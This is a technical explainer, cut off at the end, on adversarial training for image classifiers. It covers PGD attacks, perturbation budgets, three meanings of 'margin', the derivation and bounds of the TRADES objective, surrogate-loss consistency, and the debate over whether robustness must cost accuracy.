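# TRADES and margin-based adversarial training, and the effect of giving each class its own margin

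## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and three meanings of margin

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The model's error rate was 1.6%. It rose to 99% when they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range in the most damaging direction, although people can still read such digits easily.

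The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer perturbs the training images in this way and trains the model to label them correctly. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a variant named TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for how far the worst small perturbation moves the prediction. Models trained by either method resist attack much better on some classes of image than on others, and several research groups have tried to narrow the gap by perturbing some classes more strongly during training. Papers on the subject use the word "margin" for at least three different quantities, which often causes confusion.

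### Scores, probabilities and losses

A classifier with $K$ classes and parameters $\theta$ computes $K$ scores for an input $x$, one per class: $f_\theta(x) = (f^1_\theta(x), \dots, f^K_\theta(x))$. The literature also calls these scores logits. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp(f^i_\theta(x))}{\sum_{j} \exp(f^j_\theta(x))}$$

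Training needs a number that is low when the model gives the true class $y$ a high probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, write directly in terms of the scores:

$$L_{CE}(x, y) = \log \sum_j \exp(f^j_\theta(x)) - f^y_\theta(x) = -\log p_y(x)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same classes:

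$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a model scores an image of a cat at 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. The softmax probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the cross-entropy is 0.41 (with natural logarithms). If a perturbation swaps the top two scores, the cross-entropy rises to 1.41, and the KL divergence between the old prediction and the new one is 0.42. Unlike cross-entropy, the KL divergence doesn't depend on the label "cat", since it measures only how far the prediction has moved. The order of $p$ and $q$ generally matters, though both orders give the same value in this example.

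Most of the experiments on class differences use three image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both created by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, each contain 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. STL-10, hosted by Stanford University, is modelled on CIFAR-10 but has larger images of 96 × 96 pixels, with only 5,000 labelled training images and 8,000 test images across its ten classes.

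### The threat model and the perturbation budget

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can do. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) express it as a set of allowed perturbations around each input. The attacker's knowledge also matters. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker does not have the parameters and may have to build attacks using a substitute model.

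The usual set of allowed perturbations for images is a ball in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i \lvert \delta_i \rvert \le \epsilon$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, which is normally 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A digital image usually stores each pixel as three colour values (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255, and most software divides these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to eight levels in either direction. If a pixel has red at 120, green at 64 and blue at 3, red can end up anywhere from 112 to 128 and green from 56 to 72. Blue can only range from 0 to 11 because the altered image must still be a valid one, a requirement that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field,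 states. Papers also write this budget as 8 or as 0.031, which is slightly less than eight levels.

Eight levels is a small change to one colour value, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image at once. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to show why this matters. If the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, the worst perturbation within a budget $\epsilon$ shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, so for a fixed budget the shift grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the output shifts by nearly one unit.

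The $\ell_\infty$ ball is a convenient but imperfect approximation of the set of images that look the same to a person. It excludes most small rotations, which people barely notice, and can include changes that they do notice. Ding and colleagues cite work showing that commonly used budgets do not always keep the perturbation invisible.

### One step of projected gradient descent

To attack an image within the budget, one looks for the perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in repeated small steps. Writing $x^t$ for the perturbed image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ for the step size, one step is

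$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, holding the model's parameters fixed. The sign of the gradient shows whether to move each value up or down to raise the loss. The attacker uses only this sign, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then moves any value outside the allowed region to the nearest edge. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball this is clipping, which *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) gives as $\min(\max(\cdot,\, x - \epsilon),\, x + \epsilon)$, where $x$ is the original image at every step. A second clip keeps the values between 0 and 1.

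The red value in our example started at 120, with a budget of eight levels and a step of two. If earlier steps have brought it to 127 and the gradient is positive, the next step takes it to 129, which is outside the budget, so the projection sets it to 128. If the gradient is negative, the step takes it to 125 and the projection changes nothing.

These attacks use only the sign of each gradient coordinate because the loss is roughly linear in the input over a small region, and the best way to increase a linear function inside an $\ell_\infty$ ball is to move every coordinate as far as the ball allows, even if that coordinate has little effect. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of the full size $\epsilon$, which they named the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) replaced the single step with several smaller ones, clipping after each.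 Mądry and colleagues also began each run from a random point inside the ball. Their attack is called projected gradient descent because it descends on the loss with its sign reversed, which increases the loss itself.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because a neural network's loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar loss values, with no outliers. This is good evidence that more restarts of PGD add little on those models, but weaker evidence about other attacks. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated, much higher maxima might exist where gradient methods rarely reach.

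### Standard adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues put the attack inside the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big)$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current model, then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of two levels each, within a budget of eight. From here on, "standard adversarial training" means training only on PGD examples in this way.

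By Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, reducing the loss at one perturbed image also reduces the worst loss over the whole ball, provided the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily throughout training, which is a practical justification rather than a proof.

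The objective also assumes that every image in the ball has the label $y$. A larger budget extends this assumption to a larger region around each training image. If two classes look alike, the assumption may be hard to satisfy for both at once.

### Natural, robust and worst-class accuracy

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker perturbs every test image within the budget. An image that the model misclassifies without any perturbation counts as a failure in both, so robust accuracy under the worst possible attack cannot exceed natural accuracy.

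Nobody can run the worst possible attack on a large network, however. A reported robust accuracy always belongs to a particular attack and a particular budget, and a number without both is close to useless. One CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues illustrates the point, with a budget of eight levels throughout:

| Attack on the same model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (natural accuracy) | 87.3% |
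| FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, black-box (built on a separately trained copy) | 64.2% |

The model is the same in every row. A developer who tested it only with FGSM would overstate its robustness by at least ten percentage points. Each figure is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, because another perturbation might succeed where the attack failed. Stronger attacks such as AutoAttack often lower the figure further.

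An average can also hide large differences between classes. Worst-class robust accuracy is the lowest robust accuracy of any single class. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a network with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and measured an average robust accuracy of 49.8%, but a worst-class robust accuracy of only 21.3%. The average and worst-class natural accuracies were 82.0% and 65.7%.

Worst-class accuracy is noisier than average accuracy because it depends on far fewer images. A CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so an accuracy near 21% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points from sampling alone. On CIFAR-100, where each class has 100 test images, the same TRADES baseline scored 1.3% on its worst class, or roughly one correct image. A method that doubles this accuracy may have classified only one more image correctly.

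### Class margin, distance margin and score margin

Each of the three margins has its own definition, and papers often leave out the adjective.

| Term | Definition | Name in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Class margin, $\epsilon_y$ | The perturbation budget used in training for examples of class $y$ | "Adversarial margin" in Lee and colleagues |
| Distance margin | The length of the shortest perturbation that makes the model misclassify the input | "Margin" in Ding and colleagues |
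| Score margin | The true class's score minus the highest score of any other class | "Logit margin" in Ding and colleagues, who use the opposite sign in their loss |

The developer chooses the class margin before or during training. The distance margin and the score margin are properties of a trained model at a particular input.

A toy example shows how they differ. An image of a cat has two grey pixels with brightness levels $x_1 = 120$ and $x_2 = 165$. The model's score for cat is $0.3\,x_1 = 36$ and its score for dog is $0.2\,x_2 = 33$, so the model correctly predicts cat, with a score margin of 3.

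The most damaging perturbation darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by the same amount. Each level of change narrows the gap between the two scores by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. After six levels both scores equal 34.2, and a tie counts as an error, so the distance margin is 6/255.

Now suppose the developer trains cats with a class margin of 8/255. The attack can change the pixels to 112 and 173, where dog beats cat by 34.6 to 33.6 and the cross-entropy is 1.31, up from 0.05 on the unaltered image. With a class margin of 4/255, the attack can only reach 116 and 169, where cat still leads by one point and the loss is 0.31. The larger class margin therefore pushes the decision boundary away from this cat more strongly. The boundary may not move by eight levels, or at all, because the dogs on the other side also push on it.

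The score margin is the easiest of the three to misread. Multiplying both scores in the example by ten raises the score margin from 3 to 30 and reduces the cross-entropy on the unaltered image almost to zero, but the distance margin is still 6/255 and the model is exactly as easy to fool. A high score margin alone is therefore not evidence of robustness, and comparing score margins across models can be very misleading.

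Robustness depends on the distance margin, since a correctly classified image survives every attack within a budget $\epsilon$ exactly when its distance margin is greater than $\epsilon$. This margin is also the hardest to compute. The toy model is linear, so division is enough, but the exact calculation is generally intractable for a deep network. A successful attack at 8/255 shows that the distance margin is at most 8/255, but a failed attack does not prove that it is larger.

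The class margin used in training must also be kept separate from the attack budget used in testing. A developer might train on cat images with a margin of 10/255 and dog images with a margin of 6/255, but a fair comparison uses the same attack budget for both, usually 8/255. Otherwise, a class could appear more robust because its test was easier.

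## How the TRADES objective is derived

Zhang and colleagues derive TRADES for a problem with two classes. The labels are $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the model computes a single score $f(x)$, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. The product $y f(x)$ serves as the score margin, since it is positive when the prediction is correct. The attacker can replace $x$ with any $x'$ in $B(x, \epsilon)$, the ball of inputs within the perturbation budget.

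### Robust error equals natural error plus boundary error

Natural error and robust error are one minus the corresponding accuracies. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary:

$$\mathcal{R}_{nat}(f) = \Pr[f(X)Y \le 0]$$

$$\mathcal{R}_{rob}(f) = \Pr[\exists X' \in B(X, \epsilon): f(X')Y \le 0]$$

$$\mathcal{R}_{bdy}(f) = \Pr[f(X)Y > 0 \text{ and } \exists X' \in B(X, \epsilon): f(X')f(X) \le 0]$$

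The derivation starts from the identity $\mathcal{R}_{rob}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{nat}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{bdy}(f)$, which holds because each labelled input counts equally on both sides. If the model misclassifies an input, that input adds to the robust error and the natural error but not to the boundary error. If the model classifies it correctly, $f(X)$ and $Y$ have the same sign, so $f(X')Y \le 0$ exactly when $f(X')f(X) \le 0$. The input then adds to the robust error exactly when it adds to the boundary error.

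The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues in the previous section has a boundary error of 41.5% under 20-step PGD, which is the gap between its natural and robust accuracy. About three quarters of its errors under that attack were on images it classifies correctly without the attack.

### Two classifiers on alternating intervals

Reducing one part of the sum can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues show this with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a range they divide into intervals of length $\epsilon$. All inputs in an interval have the same label, and the labels alternate between −1 and +1 from one interval to the next, starting with −1.

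The Bayes classifier, which predicts the more probable label at every input, makes no mistakes here, but every input is within $\epsilon$ of an interval with the other label, so an attacker can fool it everywhere. A classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong on half the inputs, but it has no decision boundary for an attacker to cross.

| | Bayes classifier | Always +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
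| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |

No classifier has a robust error below 1/2 on this problem. Different classifiers achieve the lowest natural error and the lowest robust error, even when the data distribution is known perfectly.

### Surrogate losses and calibration

Gradient descent cannot minimise these errors directly. Each error counts mistakes, and a small change to the parameters usually does not change the count, so the gradient is usually zero. Developers instead minimise a surrogate loss $\phi(y f(x))$, such as the hinge loss $\phi(\alpha) = \max(1 - \alpha, 0)$. They then need to know whether a low surrogate loss implies a low error.

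Suppose that an input $x$ has the label +1 with probability $\eta$. If the model gives it a score of $\alpha$, the expected surrogate loss there is

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1 - \eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

A loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever $\eta$ differs from 1/2, the best score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score overall. For the hinge loss with $\eta = 0.8$, the best score is 1, which has an expected loss of 0.4. The best score that isn't positive is 0, which has an expected loss of 1. The gap is 0.6, so the hinge loss meets this condition at $\eta = 0.8$, and the same calculation works for the other values.

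The $\psi$-transform expresses this gap as a function of $\theta = |2\eta - 1|$, which is the extra error from predicting the less likely label. Formally, $\psi$ is the largest convex function that never exceeds the gap. For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta) = \theta$. In the example, the wrong sign adds 0.6 to the hinge loss and raises the error by the same amount, from 0.2 to 0.8.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), on whose work Zhang and colleagues build, proved that for every classifier and every distribution

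$$\mathcal{R}_{nat}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{nat} \le \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_\phi$ is the average surrogate loss, and an asterisk marks the lowest value that any classifier can reach. The inverse of $\psi$ therefore converts excess loss into a limit on excess error. This limit depends heavily on which loss is used. An excess hinge loss of 0.02 limits the excess error to at most 0.02, but the same excess in the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, limits it only to about 0.17.

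### The upper bound

Theorem 3.1 of the TRADES paper extends this guarantee to robust error. For any non-negative, classification-calibrated loss with $\phi(0) \ge 1$, any classifier, any distribution and any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathcal{R}_{rob}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{nat} \le \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E} \max_{X' \in B(X,\epsilon)} \phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big)$$

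The left side of the bound is the robust error minus the lowest possible natural error. Since the robust error is the natural error plus the boundary error, the left side equals the excess natural error plus the boundary error. The inequality of Bartlett and colleagues bounds the excess natural error, and the last term on the right side bounds the boundary error.

Zhang and colleagues first drop the condition that the model classifies the input correctly. This can only increase the probability, because it now includes misclassified inputs near the boundary. It is now the probability that some $X'$ in the ball gets the opposite prediction to $X$, meaning that $f(X')f(X)$ is negative or zero. Dividing this product by a positive $\lambda$ does not change its sign. The losses they consider, including the hinge and logistic losses, are all decreasing and are at least 1 at zero, so $\phi$ is at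 least 1 whenever its argument is negative or zero. The average of the largest value of $\phi$ in each ball is therefore at least as large as the share of vulnerable inputs.

Dropping the condition removes the label from the last term, which compares the model's two predictions only with each other. The price is modest. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that excess natural error plus the probability of a changeable prediction is never more than twice the true excess robust error. (This is a different Zhang.)

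Replacing the yes-or-no count with $\phi$ can loosen the bound more, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$. Suppose an input has a score of 2 and the attacker can reduce it only to 0.5, so the input is safe. With the hinge loss, the penalty is 0 for $\lambda = 1$ but 0.75 for $\lambda = 4$. If the attacker can reach −0.5, the penalty is 2 for $\lambda = 1$ and 1.25 for $\lambda = 4$, although a count would give 1 in both cases. A small $\lambda$ therefore gives an accurate penalty for safe inputs but an exaggerated one for vulnerable inputs. The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by ten changes the penalty in the same way as dividing $\lambda$ by 100.

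### The lower bound and what "tightest" means

Zhang and colleagues describe their bound as the tightest possible, on the strength of Theorem 3.2. It adds the condition that $\phi$ falls to zero for large positive arguments. Then, for any level of excess robust error $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and any tolerance $\xi > 0$, there is some distribution, some classifier and some $\lambda$ for which the excess robust error is exactly $\theta$ and

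$$\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi \le \psi\Big(\theta - \mathbb{E}\max_{X' \in B(X,\epsilon)} \phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big)\Big) + \xi$$

Theorem 3.1 gives the same inequality in the opposite direction, without $\xi$, so the two bounds differ only by $\xi$. No smaller bound of the same form holds for every distribution and every classifier. This is a worst-case result, and the bound may be loose for a particular dataset and network.

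In the proof's worst case, the classifier predicts −1 everywhere, while the Bayes classifier predicts +1 everywhere. For example, suppose that every input has the label +1 with probability 0.8 and the model's score is always −0.01. Its natural error is 0.8, against a minimum of 0.2, so the excess is 0.6. The excess hinge loss is 0.606, and with $\lambda = 0.0001$ the penalty is zero. The bound is almost exact, but this classifier has no decision boundary, so it has no boundary error. The proof shows that the natural-error part of the bound is tight, but it gives no evidence that the penalty, which is the new part of TRADES, closely tracks the boundary error when that error is large.

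### A check on handwritten 1s and 3s

Zhang and colleagues tested the bound by training a small convolutional network to separate the digits 1 and 3 in MNIST, with the hinge loss and a perturbation budget of 0.1. An ordinary classifier made no errors and reached a hinge loss of zero, so they set the minimum error and minimum hinge loss in the bound to zero. They estimated the worst perturbations with 20 steps of PGD. The right side of the bound exceeded the left by 0.0059 to 0.0068, which they describe as very small.

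| $\lambda$ | Robust error (left side) | Gap | Bound (right side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0057 | 0.0067 | 0.0124 |
| 3 | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 0.0118 |
| 4 | 0.0063 | 0.0068 | 0.0131 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0059 | 0.0125 |

The gap is small in absolute terms because the task is very easy, but it is about as large as the robust error, so the bound overstates the error by a factor of roughly two. That is respectable for a learning-theory bound, since many exceed 1 and are therefore uninformative. But this result comes from one pair of easily separated digits, which gives little reason to expect the same factor on CIFAR-10, where robust errors are near 50%.

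### From the theorem to the training program

The objective that developers actually minimise is

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big\{ \mathcal{L}(f(X), Y) + \beta \max_{X' \in B(X,\epsilon)} \mathcal{L}(f(X), f(X')) \Big\}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is cross-entropy and $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is the robustness penalty. On the alternating intervals, the two-class version of the objective leads to the Bayes classifier as $\beta$ approaches zero and to the constant classifier as $\beta$ grows. The next section reports how $\beta$ affects real models.

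Several parts of the theorem do not survive the change:

- Zhang and colleagues drop $\psi^{-1}$ for simplicity and rely on $\lambda$ to make up for it. Nothing is lost with the hinge loss, but cross-entropy has a curved $\psi$, and no fixed weight can reproduce a curve.
- In the theorem, $\lambda$ divides the scores inside the loss. In the multi-class objective, $1/\lambda$ multiplies the whole penalty. The theorem therefore offers no guidance on the value of $\beta$.
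- The proof covers two classes. Zhang and colleagues call the extension to more classes a heuristic. It replaces the product $f(X')f(X)$ with the cross-entropy between two predicted distributions, which equals their KL divergence plus a term that the attacker cannot change.
- PGD only approximates the inner maximum. If it misses the worst perturbation, the penalty is too low and the sum may no longer be an upper bound on anything.
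- The theorem concerns averages over the whole data distribution, while training uses a finite sample. Zhang and colleagues leave the finite-sample analysis to future work.

The theorem is best treated as motivation for the form of the objective. It provides no robustness certificate for a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, so the developer has to measure the model's robust accuracy.

### Whether surrogate losses are consistent under attack

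Calibration is a condition on each input separately. Developers want consistency, which means that any sequence of classifiers whose surrogate loss approaches its minimum also has an error that approaches its minimum. In ordinary classification, the two properties are equivalent for continuous losses of the form $\phi(yf(x))$. Under attack, they are no longer equivalent, because the loss at one input depends on the scores throughout a ball around it, which overlaps with the balls around other inputs.

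Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, proved that no convex loss of this form is calibrated under attack, and hence none is consistent. This rules out the hinge and logistic losses. Convex losses fail at inputs where both labels are equally likely. A score of zero is one of the scores that minimize the loss there, so scores very close to zero can change sign within the ball while barely increasing the loss.

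Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, adapt a short counterexample. Both classes have the same uniform distribution over a ball, and the attacker's budget is large enough to move any input to any other. The best possible robust error is 1/2, which any constant classifier achieves. If a classifier gives a score of $1/n$ at the centre and $-1/n$ everywhere else, its worst-case surrogate loss approaches the minimum, $\phi(0)$, as $n$ grows. But the attacker can move any input to a point with a score of either sign, so the robust error is 1 for every $n$.

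Frank and Niles-Weed also found the exact dividing line. Under mild assumptions, a loss is consistent under attack if and only if

$$\inf_\alpha \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha)\big) < \phi(0)$$

so that a tied input makes the model commit to one side. The ramp-shaped loss $\min(1, \max(1 - \alpha/\rho, 0))$ passes, because a score of $\rho$ costs 1/2 on average and a score of zero costs 1. A sigmoid loss shifted to the right passes too. For the ramp-shaped loss, they also proved that the excess robust error is at most proportional to the excess loss. Results that only characterise consistency give no such rate, as *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) points out.

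These results concern the worst-case loss with the true label, $\max \phi(f(X')Y)$, the objective of standard adversarial training. TRADES has a different objective, and the counterexample does not apply to it. With the hinge loss and $\lambda = 1$, the classifiers in the sequence have a natural loss of 1 and a penalty close to 1. A constant score of 1 has the same natural loss and no penalty, so the TRADES objective is lower for the constant classifier, as it should be. This does not prove that TRADES is consistent in general.

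The negative results may also matter less in practice than they seem to. Meunier and colleagues proved that if some classifier has zero robust error, then every loss that is calibrated in the ordinary sense is consistent under attack for that distribution. So convex losses fail only where the attacker can make the classes overlap. The debate about the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is also mainly about whether this happens with real images.

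### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Models trained to be robust lose natural accuracy, and the alternating intervals example proves that this is unavoidable for some data distributions. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) describes another example, from Tsipras and colleagues (2019). One feature equals the label except for occasional flips, and many others are Gaussian, with a mean of $r$ or $-r$ depending on the label. Each Gaussian feature predicts the label only weakly, but together they predict it almost perfectly, so a highly accurate classifier must use them. An attacker who can change each feature by up to $2r$ can shift all of them to values typical of the other class.

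In both examples the attacker can erase most or all of the evidence for the true label. To check whether this is possible with real images, Yang and colleagues measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. In the CIFAR-10 training set the smallest such distance is 0.212, or 54 levels, while the attacker's usual budget is eight. After they removed three faulty examples from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, its smallest distance was 0.094, or 24 levels, the lowest of their four datasets.

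They then proved that if all classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class has perfect natural accuracy and perfect robust accuracy for a budget of $r$. A perturbation of less than $r$ leaves an image closer to its own class than to any other, so the prediction stays the same. For CIFAR-10, this would allow a budget of up to 27 levels. The paper concludes that the trade-off is not inherent. Hongyang Zhang, the first author of the TRADES paper, is one of its co-authors.

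The argument has two weak points. First, two images are 54 levels apart in $\ell_\infty$ if just one of their 3,072 colour values differs by that much, so wide separation in a finite sample is not very surprising. Yang and colleagues accept that the underlying classes might come closer together than the collected images do, although they expect such cases to be rare. Second, the ideal classifier needs the distance to every possible cat, including those that nobody has photographed. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) addresses this second problem with its "No Free Robustness" theorem, which concerns a family of distributions for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learner can always reach perfect natural accuracy. According to the paper, these two facts do not imply that a learner can also find the robust classifier.

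Finite data can produce a trade-off even when none exists in the distribution. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with linear regression, where the learner picks the smallest parameters that fit the data. Suppose the true parameters for two features are 1 and 0, and the training data contain no information about either. The learner sets both to 0, which is correct only for the second. Adding one correctly labelled example in which both features equal 1 forces the two parameters to sum to 1, and the smallest solution is 0.5 and 0.5. This halves the error in the first parameter but makes the second wrong. If the variance of the second feature is more than three times that of the first, the test error goes up.

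More data should then shrink the trade-off, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of natural accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 did fall as the training set grew. They also studied robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled images and a second model trains robustly on everything. In noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, they proved that this removes the trade-off completely. On CIFAR-10 they added 500,000 unlabelled images and tested with 20-step PGD at 8/255:

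| Training method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Self-training with standard adversarial training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With TRADES, the extra images raised both accuracies and recovered about half of the lost natural accuracy. This is strong evidence that a large part of the usual loss comes from a shortage of data. The experiment can't show whether the remaining 5.5 points come from the same shortage, the training method or the data distribution.

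Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) reach the opposite conclusion under different assumptions. They let the probability of the label +1 vary smoothly across the input space and pass through 1/2. If the more likely label switches within a narrow region, a classifier can ignore the switch and lose some natural accuracy, or follow it and make every input near the new boundary vulnerable. Ignoring the switch does less harm when the region is narrow compared with the size of the attack. In the worst case, some loss of accuracy or robustness is unavoidable even when the distribution is known exactly.

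They also calculate how the smallest achievable increase in error under attack depends on the natural error that the developer accepts. In one case covered by their theorem, with an attack radius of 0.01 and ignoring constants, this increase is about 0.1 if the developer accepts an excess natural error of only 0.001. Accepting 0.03 reduces the increase to about 0.03, and accepting more doesn't reduce it further. For some attack sizes, no method can achieve the best possible learning rate for both natural and robust error, but the penalty can be mild. In their worked example, achieving the best natural rate multiplies the excess robust error by about $n^{1/24}$ for $n$ training examples, which is only 1.6 when $n$ is 50,000.

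The two sides disagree more about what images are like than about the mathematics. Zhang, Peng and Yang assume that inputs occur everywhere in the space, including the ambiguous region between classes. Yang and colleagues found almost no images in that region in four curated datasets, at the perturbation budgets researchers normally use. For those datasets and budgets, the evidence favours the view that better data and training could recover most of the lost accuracy. That view has weaker support for larger budgets and for classes whose images shade into one another.

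## Running TRADES and choosing its regularisation weight

For each batch of images, TRADES attacks the images, measures how far the attack moved the model's predictions, and updates the parameters to reduce both the ordinary loss and this movement. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the movement counts relative to the ordinary loss, and therefore how much natural accuracy the model loses in exchange for robustness.

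### The algorithm line by line

Zhang and colleagues set out the algorithm in pseudocode. For a batch of $m$ images, an attack step size $\eta_1$ and a learning rate $\eta_2$, it has three stages:

1. **Start.** Add a little Gaussian noise to each image: $x_i' = x_i + 0.001\,\xi_i$, where each coordinate of $\xi_i$ has mean zero and variance one.
2. **Attack.** Repeat $K$ times: $x_i' \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_i' + \eta_1\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i'}\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i), f_\theta(x_i')))\big)$.
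3. **Update.** Change the parameters once: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta_2}{m}\sum_i \nabla_\theta\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i), f_\theta(x_i'))\big]$.

The attack does nothing without the noise in the first stage. The penalty compares the prediction on $x_i'$ with the prediction on $x_i$. When the two images are identical, the predictions are too, so the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so none of the $K$ steps would move the image. The penalty would stay at zero and the model would train as if $\beta$ were zero. Standard adversarial training can start from the clean image because its attack increases the loss on the true label, which generally has a non-zero gradient there.

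The starting noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level. This is enough to start the attack because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so the first step is full-sized however small the gradient is. Close to the clean image, the KL divergence grows with the square of the perturbation, and its gradient is roughly the noise multiplied by a matrix that describes how sensitive the prediction is in each direction. The first step is therefore better than a random one, because it favours directions in which the prediction changes quickly.

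The second stage is the PGD attack described earlier, except that the model's prediction on the clean image replaces the true label. This prediction stays fixed throughout the attack.

In the third stage, the attacked images are fixed and only the parameters change. The predictions for the clean and attacked images both depend on the parameters, so an update can reduce the penalty by moving either prediction towards the other.

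The original settings for CIFAR-10 were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Perturbation budget $\epsilon$ | 0.031 (7.9 levels) |
| Attack step size $\eta_1$ | 0.007 (1.8 levels) |
| Attack steps $K$ | 10 |
| Learning rate $\eta_2$ | 0.1 |
| Batch size | 128 |
| Epochs (passes through the training images) | 100 |
| $\beta$ in the main experiments | 1 or 6 |

Five steps in one direction take a colour value to the edge of its allowed range, leaving five more to correct values that first moved the wrong way. For MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, Zhang and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01.

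Papers that report results for "TRADES" have not always run this algorithm. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large study of robust fine-tuning, uses the TRADES loss for the update but finds the attacked images by maximising cross-entropy with the true label. This attack can start from the clean image, for the reason given above. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite combination in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models. To separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the training loss, they maximised the KL divergence in the attack and used cross-entropy on the attacked images for the update.

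### One loss worked by hand

Suppose an image belongs to the first of three classes. The model gives the clean image probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the attacked image (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), so the attack has succeeded. The two parts of the loss are

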